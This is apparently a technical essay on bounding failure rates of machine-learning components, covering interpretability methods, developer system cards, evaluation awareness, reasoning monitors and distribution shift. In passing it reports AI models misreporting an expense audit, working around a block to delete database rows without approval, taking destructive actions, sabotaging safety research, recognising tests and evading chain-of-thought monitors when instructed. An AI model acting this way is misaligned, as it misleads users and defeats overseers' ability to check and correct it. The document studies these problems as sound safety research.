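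*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) aims to estimate probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹ by splitting a rare event into a series of more common ones. The method gives each text a score, such as how close the token comes to being the model's top choice. It then estimates the share of random texts that reach a low score, the share of those that also reach a slightly higher score, and so on. Multiplying these shares gives the final probability. If there are nine steps and each share is 10%, the result is 10⁻⁹. With 1,000 texts at each step, this takes 9,000 texts, whereas random sampling would need about a billion for the event to occur once on average.

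The method requires representative texts at each step, and these are difficult to find. If the search misses an unusual kind of text that often produces the token, the estimate will be too low. Small errors also multiply, so if each of the nine shares is 20% too low, the final estimate is about one-seventh of the true value.

Researchers therefore need a way to judge estimates across many orders of magnitude. Underestimates can hide real failures, while overestimates cause false alarms and waste auditors' time. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* introduces a family of proper scoring rules for this purpose. Under a proper rule, the true probability gets the best expected score, so deliberately guessing high or low can't improve the expected score.

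A good average score still doesn't turn an estimate into a bound. If an engineer has a valid proof, learning more about the network can improve her bound but never forces her to lower it. A heuristic estimate of a failure rate can move in either direction as she learns more, and unlike the binomial bound, it has no confidence level. She could check how often similar estimates have been right, but mostly for events that happen often enough to be counted.

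An estimate for typical inputs also offers little protection against someone who searches for the worst ones. If an attacker can find an input for which all 100 errors subtract, it doesn't matter that such inputs are rare in ordinary use.

She can still use an estimate to decide where to test, for example by starting with the kinds of road scene where it predicts the most failures. But if the estimate puts the overall failure rate at one in a billion and the network then passes 3,000 independent tests, the tests support an upper bound of 0.1%. Any lower figure rests only on the assumption of independence.

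## How far do these methods reach in large language models?

Large language models such as Claude and GPT are far bigger than any network for which researchers have found a useful compact proof. A bound on their performance is also harder to state. Borg and colleagues could limit SMIRK to clear daylight and one pedestrian, but a general assistant accepts any text, and its developer rarely specifies an operating domain beyond a list of forbidden uses. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ possible ten-token prompts.

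A developer could randomly sample last month's conversations and use the binomial formula to bound the failure rate for that mix of conversations. The bound wouldn't cover people who deliberately try to make the model fail, or a new product in which the model runs commands on a customer's computer.

It is also less clear what counts as a failure. Failures include wrong answers, helping someone build a weapon, and deleting a database without permission. A model that refuses every request never gives a harmful answer, so a developer needs one limit on harmful answers and another on needless refusals. People can also disagree about whether a refusal was right, which makes the failures harder to count than missed pedestrians.

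### Sparse autoencoders

Most neurons in a language model respond to several unrelated things, so an engineer learns little by looking at them one at a time. Researchers think this happens because models represent more concepts than they have neurons. For example, two neurons can store three concepts as the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The neurons' two values identify a concept that is active alone, but they cancel to zero when all three are equally active, so the scheme works only when few concepts are active at once.

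A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to recover these directions. It is a small network that converts a model's internal values x into a long list of feature values, nearly all of them zero, and then calculates an approximation x̂ from that list. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (a penalty for active features).

A larger λ leaves fewer features active but makes the approximation worse. Researchers name each feature by reading the texts that activate it most strongly.

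The autoencoder is a surrogate for the model's internal values at one point in the network, and the first term measures its fidelity. A small error doesn't prove that the model uses the same features. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* on synthetic data whose true features they knew, and the autoencoders recovered only 9% of those features.

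### Replacing part of the model

Features show what a model represents, but not how it calculates one feature from another. To trace those steps, *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) builds a replacement model, in which a more readable component imitates the blocks of ordinary neurons (the MLPs). Each feature in this component takes its input from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. The attention layers are unchanged. The largest version for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, has 30 million features.

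The researchers measured fidelity on an 18-layer research model. With 10 million features, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of prompts. They used only prompts that the original completed correctly with less than 80% confidence, because easy completions would have inflated the score.

Agreement on 50% of prompts is far too low for the surrogate inequality to be useful. The original model was right on all of these prompts, so the replacement was wrong on the 50% where the two disagreed. Adding the replacement's error rate to the disagreement rate gives a limit of 100% on the original's error rate. Even 99% agreement on each token wouldn't be enough for long answers. If disagreements were independent across tokens, the two models would agree on all of a 200-token answer only about 13% of the time.

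Ameisen and colleagues therefore don't use the plain replacement to explain an answer. For each prompt, they build a local version that adds back the replacement's error at each layer and copies the original model's attention pattern. The local version's output matches the original's exactly on that prompt, but only because of these corrections, so the match isn't evidence that the two would agree on another prompt.

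The researchers draw an attribution graph from the local version. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the errors and the possible outputs, and its connections show how much each node contributes to later ones. A full graph can have millions of connections. They typically remove about nine tenths of the nodes, which reduces the share of the behaviour that the graph explains by about 20%.

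In the companion study *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which then helped to produce "Austin". To test this, they suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated features for California instead. The model answered "Sacramento". This is much better evidence than the graph alone, because they changed the model itself and correctly predicted the result.

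### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They describe their published examples as success cases and say that even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. An engineer may therefore find nothing worrying in a graph because the graph gives little insight into what the model did.

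The errors account for part of the gap. In one example graph, Ameisen and colleagues could trace 61% of the influence on the output back to the prompt through features alone. The rest came from errors that nobody can interpret. A more lenient score, which gives partial credit for incomplete paths, was 80% for the same graph.

The researchers also describe a request for password-stealing software with scrambled spelling and capital letters. The model refused it, but almost all the nodes for the scrambled words were errors, so they couldn't trace why. The replacement model imitates the original best on text like its training data. People who try to get around a model's safeguards often write text that is nothing like that data, so the graphs may be least informative about the prompts that matter most for a limit on harm.

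Copying the attention pattern leaves another gap. When Claude 3.5 Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph showed that it chose "B" because a feature had marked B as correct, but not how the model identified 1945 as the right year, because that step depended on attention. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) describes a newer method that traces the causes of each attention decision and needs no replacement model.

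The graphs also omit inactive features by default, even when their inactivity is what matters. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features that lead it to decline a question, and features for familiar names suppress the first group. If this suppression happens by mistake, the model may invent an answer, but an ordinary graph doesn't show the features that should have stopped it.

To check the graphs more generally, Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes to features in the local replacement model and in the original model, and compared the effects. One layer later, the cosine similarity between the effects was about 0.8, where 1 would mean they pointed in exactly the same direction. The differences grew substantially over later layers. The same accumulation of errors made Gross and colleagues' bounds so loose.

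### Simpler tools on practical tasks

In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether sparse autoencoders would help detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts unlike those they had trained the detectors on. They compared the autoencoders' features with a linear probe, a weighted sum of the model's internal values, w·x + b, with weights learned from labelled examples. The probe did better and took little compute to run. Partly because of this result, the team gave fundamental research on autoencoders a lower priority.

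This result may not settle whether autoencoders can find unknown faults. A probe needs labelled examples of what it detects, whereas an autoencoder produces features without labels, and one of them might reveal a problem nobody had thought to label. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested some uses of this kind, including finding spurious correlations and poor-quality datasets. The autoencoders seemed promising at first, but simple methods achieved similar results. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the same researchers report that the apparent advantage disappeared whenever they looked hard for a strong alternative.

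These results don't rule out that autoencoders are useful for other tasks, and Anthropic continued to use them. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of Anthropic's methods for assessing Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, the company's researchers trained an autoencoder on a layer about two thirds of the way through the model. Its features included "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion". *Section 4b*, a summary of the same assessment, describes an automated system that sampled transcripts during training and monitored features for concepts such as deception.

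### Internal evidence in a release decision

A system card is a report that a developer publishes with a new model, describing its abilities and safety test results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, which it released in July, includes an analysis of the model's internals with a different tool, a natural language autoencoder, which translates the model's internal values at each token into a short description in words. Anthropic gave these descriptions to another Claude model and asked it to look for cases where they conflicted with Opus 5's written reasoning or contained something Opus 5 had not expressed. People then reviewed the main patterns.

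In one case, Opus 5 was auditing expenses and noticed that two rules would count the same receipt twice. It planned in its written reasoning to point this out. The descriptions decoded at the same tokens included "the grader likely won't care", although nobody had mentioned a grader. The final report gave the double-counted total without a note. In another case, the model worked around a block to delete rows from a database. The user had not approved this, but the descriptions suggested that the model treated the user as having done so.

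These are useful leads that a reader of the final answers alone would have missed. They don't show how often such things happen, because Anthropic lists six recurring patterns without frequencies and mostly analysed transcripts that its monitoring had already flagged as concerning. It also used an earlier version of the model. The descriptions come from a learned component that could be wrong, so if a description conflicts with the written reasoning, that alone doesn't show which is unfaithful.

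Anthropic concluded that the risk of seriously harmful outcomes from misaligned actions by its models was "very low", though higher than before Mythos Preview. It based this conclusion mainly on the model's behaviour in tests and in use within the company, its limited ability to evade monitoring, and comparisons with earlier models. It used analysis of the model's internals to check the behavioural tests. Neither the conclusion nor that analysis gives a numerical limit on how often the model will act harmfully.

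Anthropic drew a similar kind of conclusion from internal evidence in its assessment of Claude Mythos 5. The model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, and the analysis indicated that it represented those actions as transgressive while it took them. This helps explain why the model took the actions, which matters because a misunderstanding would call for a different remedy, but it doesn't show how often the model takes them.

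One of the safeguards around Opus 5 uses the model's internal values more directly. A probe checks these values in all traffic for signs of harmful cyber activity and passes anything suspicious to a second model, which helps decide whether to block it. An engineer can bound the miss rate of such a system by testing it on labelled attacks. If the probe caught 95% of attacks and the second model confirmed 90% of those, the system would stop 85.5%. Even with a perfect second model, the system could stop at most 95%, because the second model never receives what the probe misses. These bounds would apply only to attacks like the labelled ones.

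### When a model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in use, so the failure rate measured in testing can be too low even if a person couldn't tell the test prompts from real ones.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested a pre-release version of Opus 5, and Anthropic published its findings in full. In one experiment, the institute gave each model a record that appeared to show it working as a research assistant and starting to sabotage AI safety research, then checked whether it would actively continue. The institute also asked the models to tell real conversations from synthetic copies, where guessing would be right half the time.

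| Model | Continued the sabotage | Reasoning and output differed | Told real conversations from copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.1% | 1.6% | 95% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 13.6% | 15.6% | 88% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.8% | 5.4% | 86% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 1.7% | 5.0% | 84% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.8% | 2.7% | 72% |

Opus 5 behaved best of the five models and was also the best at recognising real conversations. Recognition can't fully explain good behaviour, because Mythos 5 was second best at it and behaved worst. But we can't tell from the table how much of Opus 5's low rate of bad behaviour depends on recognition.

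The 0.1% is 2 cases in 1,482. If the 1,482 were independent random tests, the binomial formula would give a 95% upper bound of about 0.42%. But if the model recognised 90% of them as tests and always behaved well in those, only the other 10% would show how it behaves in use, so its rate in use could be as high as 0.42% / 0.10 = 4.2%. If it recognised 99% of them, the limit would be 42%, and if it recognised all of them, the tests would give no limit.

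Nobody knows the right percentage to put into this calculation. Opus 5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 9.8% of runs when it started the task from scratch and in 2.8% of runs in the sabotage experiment. Those figures count only what it wrote, and the institute notes some evidence that models can act on an awareness of being tested without writing about it. The 95% in the table shows that Opus 5 could make the distinction when asked, but it may not do so unprompted.

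Internal analysis can help here, because researchers can look for the representation of a test as well as the words. Among the patterns in Opus 5, Anthropic found that the model often represented a task as having a grader or a hidden test to satisfy. Researchers can also suppress the representation and repeat the test, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4.7. A simple way is to find a direction v, of length 1, that separates the model's internal values in tests from those in real use. They then replace the values x with

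x − (x · v)·v,

which removes the part of x that lies along v.

If misbehaviour becomes more common after the change, the original test probably understated it. If misbehaviour stays the same, the model may not act on its awareness of the test, or it may represent the test elsewhere too. The researchers should also remove a random direction of similar importance, since any damage to the model might make it behave worse.

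Suppose the altered model passes 3,000 independent tests without a failure. The 0.1% bound then applies to the altered model in those tests, but customers use the unaltered one. The altered model is a surrogate for how the unaltered model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test, and no one can measure their disagreement without observing the unaltered model in real use. A developer can do some of this by monitoring its own employees' use. Anthropic found that Opus 5 tried to get around restrictions or gain improper access in fewer than 0.01% of the completions it monitored inside the company. That figure comes from real use rather than artificial tests, but it leaves out any attempts the monitoring missed, and customers may use the model differently.

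### Written reasoning as an explanation

Many language models write out a chain of thought, meaning reasoning in ordinary language, before they answer. Like any explanation of a model's answer, this reasoning can be unfaithful, because the model may rely on something it never writes down, as the expense audit illustrates.

A common test adds a hint to the question. If the hint changes the answer but the reasoning never mentions it, the reasoning has left out something the model relied on. besthub.dev's *Can We Trust AI?* describes how OpenAI combines tests like this with others, such as impossible coding tasks that a model can appear to complete only by cheating. A monitor reads the reasoning and judges whether the model misbehaved. Its score is the share of misbehaviour it catches multiplied by the share of good behaviour it clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72,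 while one that flags everything scores 0.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, was harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over what it wrote and was less likely to include incriminating information. According to Forkast, a measure of this control rose from 16.1% to 60.9%. When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform in tests, and sometimes carried out sabotage tasks, without being detected. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* reports that OpenAI also found that merely telling the model about a monitor could make it shorten its reasoning disproportionately.

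OpenAI notes that most of this evidence comes from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. It found no sign of reasoning hidden in ordinary-looking text. That suggests evasion may be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning, because on harder ones the model would have to write its plan down. This limit would be valuable if it held, but OpenAI presents it as an indication and gives no failure rate.

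OpenAI also considers Astra better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour. If the monitor depends on written reasoning, the lower count could mean that Astra misbehaves less or that the monitor misses more of its misbehaviour. For example, if Sol misbehaves in 1% of tasks and the monitor catches 80% of the cases, it flags 0.8% of tasks. If Astra misbehaves just as often but the monitor catches only 40% of the cases, it flags 0.4%. A monitor that can also see the model's actions should be less vulnerable to this problem. To use the flags to set an upper limit on how often Astra misbehaves, OpenAI would need a lower limit on the monitor's detection rate for the misbehaviour that Astra actually engages in.

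### Where researchers disagree

Lindsey and colleagues are optimistic that internal analysis can sometimes reveal concerning reasoning that isn't clear from a model's answers. The audit of the expense report is an example of what they hoped for. Ameisen and colleagues expect better replacement models to make more behaviour readable. Researchers who tested autoencoders against simpler methods are more sceptical, and Kantamneni and colleagues want evidence that new methods do well against strong alternatives on practical tasks.

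Researchers also disagree about how far to trust the current assessments. Anthropic thinks evaluation awareness is unlikely to have significantly undermined its conclusions about Opus 5. The UK AI Security Institute says it can't be confident that good performance in its own tests represents how the model behaves in use. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* adds that the models Anthropic uses as evaluators come largely from the same family as the model under test, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. The same concern applies to the Claude model that searched for conflicts in Opus 5's internals.

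The Stack reports that Tomek Korbak of OpenAI said he was "deeply worried" by the decline in monitorability because he sees no good substitute for reading a model's reasoning. OpenAI concluded from the Astra results that developers need ways to audit a model beyond reading its written reasoning. Internal analysis is an obvious candidate. A developer could measure its detection rate by planting known misbehaviour in a model, but this test would have the same limitation as the one with planted trojans in image classifiers.

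## How can a bound found in testing be carried into operation?

A bound from testing applies to the test distribution, the mix of inputs on which the engineer tested the component. The mix it receives in use, called the operating distribution, is rarely the same. To carry the bound into operation, the engineer has to set an upper limit on how much this difference can raise the error rate.

### A limit for any change in the inputs

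The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. For example, if 10% of test images and 40% of operating images show night scenes, the distance is at least 0.3. A wrong answer is also an event, so

operating error ≤ test error + total variation distance.

With a test error of 1% and a distance of 0.05, the operating error may reach 6%. It gets that high if the component is wrong on all the inputs that have become more common and right on all those that have become rarer.

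For images or text, an engineer can rarely show that the distance is small. Two sets of photographs taken on the same road on the same day have no photograph in common, so comparing them directly would suggest a distance of 1. To estimate the distance more accurately, she would need to know how probable every possible image is.

Showing that the distance is large is easier. If someone mixes equal numbers of test and operating inputs, nobody can correctly identify which kind an input is more than (1 + d)/2 of the time, where d is the distance. Claude Opus 5 told real conversations from synthetic copies 95% of the time. If it judged one conversation at a time and half were real, the distance was at least 0.9, and the formula can't give a bound below 90% on the failure rate in real conversations.

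A large distance may also be harmless. A new camera with slightly different noise could make every image recognisable as new without affecting the detector. *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (2017) therefore uses the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average cost of changing the inputs of one distribution into those of the other. If the cost depends on how much the pixels change, the two cameras are close. For distributions within a distance ρ of the test distribution, the average loss is at most

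γ·ρ + the average over test inputs of max(loss − γ · cost),

where the maximum covers all possible changes to an input and γ is any non-negative number. But the engineer still has to justify ρ, and a street in fog is not a small change to the pixels of a clear one.

### Dividing the operating domain

The general limit is loose because it ignores which inputs have become more common. Suppose the engineer has shown that the error rate is at most 0.5% by day and 6% by night. If 90% of her test images show daytime scenes, the limit on the overall error rate is 0.9 · 0.5% + 0.1 · 6% = 1.05%. If only 60% of the images in operation show daytime scenes, the limit rises to 0.6 · 0.5% + 0.4 · 6% = 2.7%. The general formula would instead give 1.05% + 30%, or about 31%.

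She can estimate the share of night driving from timestamped, unlabelled images. If she can't predict that share, 6% is a limit for any mix of day and night.

The mix of images would matter a lot for SMIRK, whose detecting network missed 16% of partly hidden pedestrians. On a street with parked cars, if 10% of the images showed a partly hidden pedestrian, the overall miss rate would be about 1.6% instead of 0.18%.

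If an explanation showed that the model relies on shadows, the engineer would have a reason to treat sunny and overcast days as separate regions. She can also start from the possible accidents. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) does this for an object detector in automated parking, using hazard analysis and fault trees to find the operating conditions that matter most.

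All these calculations assume that the error rate within each region is the same in operation as in testing, and an unnoticed shortcut can make this assumption false. Suppose the detector finds pedestrians at night mainly by their outlines against lit pavement, so it misses 4% of them under street lights and 44% on unlit roads. If 95% of the night tests took place under street lights, the night error rate measured in testing is 0.95 · 4% + 0.05 · 44% = 6%. If half of the night driving in operation is on unlit roads, the night error rate there is 24%, and the overall rate is 9.9% instead of 2.7%.

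If an explanation had revealed the dependence on street lights, the engineer would have known to divide the night region again. Without one, she can allow for some change within each region by adding a distance to its error rate. *Certifying Some Distributional Fairness with Subpopulation Decomposition* (2022) derives a certificate that similarly assumes a limit on the shift within each subpopulation. For the unlit roads, the distance within the night region is 0.45, which would raise the night limit to 51%, a valid limit but too high to be useful for a brake.

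### Updating each region from field data

A carmaker can run a new detector in shadow mode, where it processes real images but does not influence the car. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) proposes using such data to keep a separate reliability estimate for each situation. For example, two levels each of rain, wind and daylight give eight situations.

The uncertainty assigned to a situation after n observations is W/(n + W), where W is usually 2. Suppose success and failure were equally likely at the outset. With 98 successes and no failures, the uncertainty is 2% and the expected failure rate is 1%. With only eight successes and no failures, the uncertainty is 20% and the expected failure rate is 10%. These expected rates are not upper bounds; for the 98 successes, the binomial formula gives a 95% upper bound of 3%.

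Sometimes the car can't determine which situation it is in. If it assigns a 70% probability to rain, a missed pedestrian counts as 0.7 of a failure in rain and 0.3 of a failure in dry weather.

Herd and colleagues tested the method on synthetic data with known failure rates and on a person detector with images from BDD100K, a driving dataset. They report that separate estimates for each situation revealed local weaknesses and gaps in the data that a single overall failure rate did not show. But these estimates also assume a roughly constant failure rate within each situation, so they would be misleading for a detector that depends on street lights unless street lighting was one of the conditions.

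### Uncertainty wrappers

Michael Kläs and others at the Fraunhofer Institute for Experimental Software Engineering developed uncertainty wrappers, which choose the regions automatically. A wrapper is a separate piece of software that gives an upper bound on the chance that the component's current output is wrong.

Engineers first list quality factors, which are conditions that might affect the component and that the system can measure while running, such as rain, distance or a dirty lens. They then run the component on labelled data, record whether each output is right, and grow a decision tree that predicts errors from the quality factors. The tree is a human-readable explanation of when the component fails.

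They then sort fresh data that represent the intended use into the leaves of the tree. For each leaf, they count the errors and calculate a binomial upper bound. In operation, the wrapper measures the quality factors, finds the matching leaf and reports that leaf's bound. A separate scope check estimates whether the input lies outside the intended use, for example because the car has left the country.

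Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs (2022), in *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates*, built a wrapper for a pedestrian detector in a driving simulator. They grew the wrapper's decision tree on about 1.2 million cases with evenly varied weather, then calculated the bounds, each at 99.99% confidence, from about 400,000 cases that followed ten years of German weather records.

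A tree's bound can jump when a pedestrian moves from 14.9 to 15.1 metres away, so smoother models were also tested. A random forest had a slightly better Brier score, at 0.119 compared with 0.122 for the tree. This score is the average squared difference between the predicted chance of an error and the outcome (1 for an error, 0 otherwise). But the part of the score due to underestimating the error rate was 0.059 for the forest and less than 0.000001 for the tree. The tree is therefore the better choice for an engineer who needs an upper limit, despite its jumps.

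*Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (Groß, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to traffic signs. The network misclassified 7.89% of individual images. Taking a majority vote over all the images of a sign up to that point in the car's approach reduced this to 5.57%. The tree also received information about the sequence, such as the share of earlier images that agreed with the current vote. For 65.9% of cases, the wrapper then gave an upper bound of 0.72% on the probability of error, with 99.9% confidence.

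This claim is much stronger than the overall error rate would support, but it depends on how many independent tests the researchers had. A leaf needs at least 956 error-free tests for a bound of 0.72% at that confidence. The data for the bounds came from 392 series of photographs, each in 28 versions with different simulated weather and lens conditions. If all the versions of a series passed or failed together, even 392 error-free series would lower the bound only to 1.7%. Groß and colleagues found strong dependence between errors within a series. When they multiplied the error probabilities of successive images as if the errors were independent, the results were far too optimistic.

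The wrapper's estimates showed no overconfidence on separate test data. But those data came from the same collection of signs and had the same kinds of simulated rain, darkness and dirt, so they don't show how well the bounds would hold on real roads. Vinaykumar and Kamasani found that training on darkened images didn't help with real night photographs, which is a reason for caution.

Groß and colleagues left out the scope check because all their data came from within the intended use. *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain* (2023), a study of blood samples, left it out for the same reason. So neither study tested the part of the wrapper that should respond when operation moves outside the tested conditions.

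### Use outside the tested scope

Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, show how the scope check could enter a numerical limit. In their invented example, a car may miss a stop sign without warning in at most 0.2% of cases. In simplified form, their limit is

unsafe rate ≤ m · (1 − d) + s · (1 − g),

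where m is the upper bound on the miss rate within scope, d is the share of those misses that the system detects while running, s is the share of use outside the scope, and g is the share of that use that it detects. They assume that the component always fails outside its scope, because nobody can test it on everything that might occur there.

The table shows the highest m that would still meet the 0.2% target as they add each consideration.

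| Consideration added | Highest bound that testing may give |
|---|---|
| Testing alone | 0.20% |
| 0.05% of use is outside the scope | 0.15% |
| The system detects at least 30% of misses | 0.21% |
| Satellite positioning detects most use outside Germany | 0.25% |
| 0.1% of the test labels are wrong | 0.15% |

The 30% is a lower confidence bound for a system that detected 85 of about 200 misses. For the last row, Kläs and colleagues assume that every wrong label hides a real miss. With testing alone, the target allows 148 misses in 100,000 images of stop signs at 99.99% confidence. Label errors at that rate would reduce this number to 63, so a carmaker might gain more by checking its labels than by collecting more images.

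The 0.05% is harder to support than the other figures. Kläs and colleagues derive it partly from vehicle data and partly from expert judgement, because statistics alone can't show how often a car will meet something new. They also doubt that anyone can justify a detection rate for advanced methods that recognise unfamiliar inputs, since no representative sample of such inputs exists. They recommend using these methods as a last line of defence but leaving them out of the calculation. An engineer can, however, measure how often a position check works.

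### Weighting small cells by their use

Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, divide the input space much more finely. Their estimate of the error rate is

λ = Σ Op_i · λ_i, summed over all cells,

where Op_i is the probability that an operating input falls in cell i, and λ_i is the chance that the component misclassifies a random input from that cell. The probabilities Op_i together form the operational profile. If use changes, the engineer can estimate a new profile from unlabelled data and keep the λ_i.

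The researchers first measure the smallest distance between examples with different labels, and make the cells smaller than that so that each cell should have a single right answer. They estimate the operational profile by smoothing the collected data. In each cell, they run the component on random inputs and count the errors. A cell without labelled data has no known right answer, so they use the answer the component gives most often there.

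They tried this on three artificial datasets with two inputs. The first two had 62,500 cells each and the third had 250,000.

| Dataset | Error on test data | Average over cells | Average weighted by use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main example | 1.80% | 0.30% | 0.49% |
| Sparse training data | 8.00% | 0.80% | 0.83% |
| Dense training data | 0.79% | 0.47% | 0.52% |

Weighting by use raised the first estimate because people used the component most often near the boundary between the two classes, where it made most of its errors. But the method assumes that the data are representative of operation. If they are, the error on test data estimates the same quantity, and for the sparse dataset that error is almost ten times as high as the method's estimate.

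Dong and colleagues see the lower figures as a sign that the models are robust. The rule for empty cells could also explain them, because it counts a cell where the component is consistently wrong as free of errors. They acknowledge that this rule is a strong assumption if such cells exist. The published confidence bounds are also unclear. The bound for the main example is 0.49%, but their formula would give 0.88% with the variance in their table, so the variance column may contain standard deviations.

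The approach is much harder to apply to images, because splitting the values of each of 784 pixels into just two ranges gives about 10²³⁶ cells. Dong and colleagues therefore used a second network to compress each image to 8 or 16 numbers, estimated the operational profile from those, and checked only a random selection of small regions around collected images. The engineer then also has to trust the compression, and the result does not account for images unlike any in the collection.

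They also applied the method to a simulated underwater vehicle and to a real ground robot that recognised traffic signs. Training the robot's detector to resist small disturbances reduced its average precision from 0.98 to about 0.81. The assessment suggested that such a large loss could make the detector less reliable overall, which a robustness test alone would not have shown. However, Burton (2022) argues in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* that nobody can perfectly characterise the input distribution for a system as complex as a self-driving car. If so, any measured failure rate only approximates the rate in operation.

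### When the operating mix is unknown

An engineer who can't predict the operating mix can calculate the worst possible error rate for any subpopulation above a certain size. If the test error is 1.05%, a subpopulation that makes up a quarter of the test distribution can't have an error rate above 1.05% / 0.25 = 4.2%, which it would reach only if it contained every error.

She gets a tighter limit if only certain conditions can change. In the day and night example, the worst quarter of the test distribution contains all the night images (10% of the total) and enough day images to make up the other 15%. That quarter is 60% day and 40% night, the same as the operating mix, so its error is also 0.4 · 6% + 0.6 · 0.5% = 2.7%. This 2.7% limit covers any operating mix in which neither day nor night is more than four times as common as in testing.

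*Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (2024) gives methods for estimating such limits even when the conditions are as complicated as a passage of text. It also warns that the limits may be overly conservative, because the worst subpopulation can be an arbitrary collection of inputs that would never occur together. All subpopulations come from the test distribution, so the limits don't cover conditions that were absent from testing, such as fog.

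Explanations can help the engineer decide what to let vary. *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* (2020) shows how to hold some distributions fixed while one relationship changes. *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (2022) gives a medical example, in which a model predicts illness partly from whether a doctor has ordered a test. In the worst case, doctors start ordering fewer tests for sick patients and more for healthy ones. If an attribution shows that a model relies heavily on test orders, the relationship between illness and test orders is the one to vary.

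### Conformal risk control

Conformal risk control, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2022, adjusts a component to meet a limit instead of measuring one. Suppose the engineer can lower a detector's threshold to miss fewer pedestrians at the cost of more false alarms. She has n labelled crossings and wants a miss rate of at most α. She chooses the highest threshold at which

(number of misses + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

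With 999 crossings and a target of 1%, she may accept up to nine misses. The expected miss rate at the next crossing is then at most 1%. That is an average over all the sets of crossings she might have collected, so the miss rate for her own threshold could be above 1%. If she had fixed the threshold in advance and seen nine misses, the 95% binomial bound on its miss rate would be about 1.6%.

The method works with any detector, however poor its confidence scores are. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) makes the same point about conformal prediction, the older method on which this one is based. An uncertainty estimate from another neural network has no guarantee of being reliable, but conformal prediction can provide one.

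But the guarantee requires exchangeability, which means that the labelled crossings and the next one would be equally probable in any order. They aren't exchangeable if the labelled crossings are mostly from summer and the next is in winter. The expected miss rate can then exceed the target by as much as the total variation distance, which is the same difficulty as with the general limit. The engineer can choose separate thresholds for day and night, but the guarantee for each still requires the days or nights in operation to resemble those in her data.

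### Finding the cause of a rise in errors

Once a component is in service, its error rate may rise for several reasons at once. Suppose the share of night driving grows from 10% to 40% and the error rate at night rises from 6% to 9%, while the daytime error rate stays at 0.5%. The overall error rate then rises by 2.85 percentage points, from 1.05% to 3.9%.

The Shapley formula can divide this increase between the two changes. If the mix changes first, it adds 1.65 points and the higher night rate adds 1.2. If the night rate changes first, it adds 0.3 points and the new mix adds 2.55. Averaging over the two orders assigns 2.1 points to the mix and 0.75 to the night rate.

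The second figure is more worrying because the engineer's limit of 2.7% allowed for more night driving but assumed that the error rate at night would not change. If the error rate rises within any region, the limit no longer holds, and she should look for a condition she has missed. She needs labelled operating data for this calculation, so she can detect the increase only after errors have occurred.

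An engineer can monitor attributions without labels. She records how much of the attribution usually falls on the pedestrian and how much on the background, for example, and investigates if the proportions change. This could reveal that the detector has begun to respond to a new kind of street sign. However, if she checks 50 such quantities every week, each with a 1% false alarm rate, and they vary independently, she will get at least one false alarm in about 40% of weeks.

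The engineer may also get no alarm when the component fails. If the photographer whose source tag the classifier used to recognise horses began tagging pictures of cars instead, and just as many pictures had tags, the attribution to the tag could look the same as before while the classifier called the cars horses. Labelling a random sample of images from operation would reveal this fault. If the classifier made no errors on 299 such images, the sample would also give a new 95% bound of 1% on its error rate under current conditions, and she wouldn't have to carry anything over from the old tests.

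### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

To test these methods convincingly, researchers would need to state a limit before deployment and then compare it with the errors that occur in service. Recent studies mostly address easier questions. Herd and colleagues found weaknesses in an existing dataset, and Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance demonstrated their method on a single parking system.

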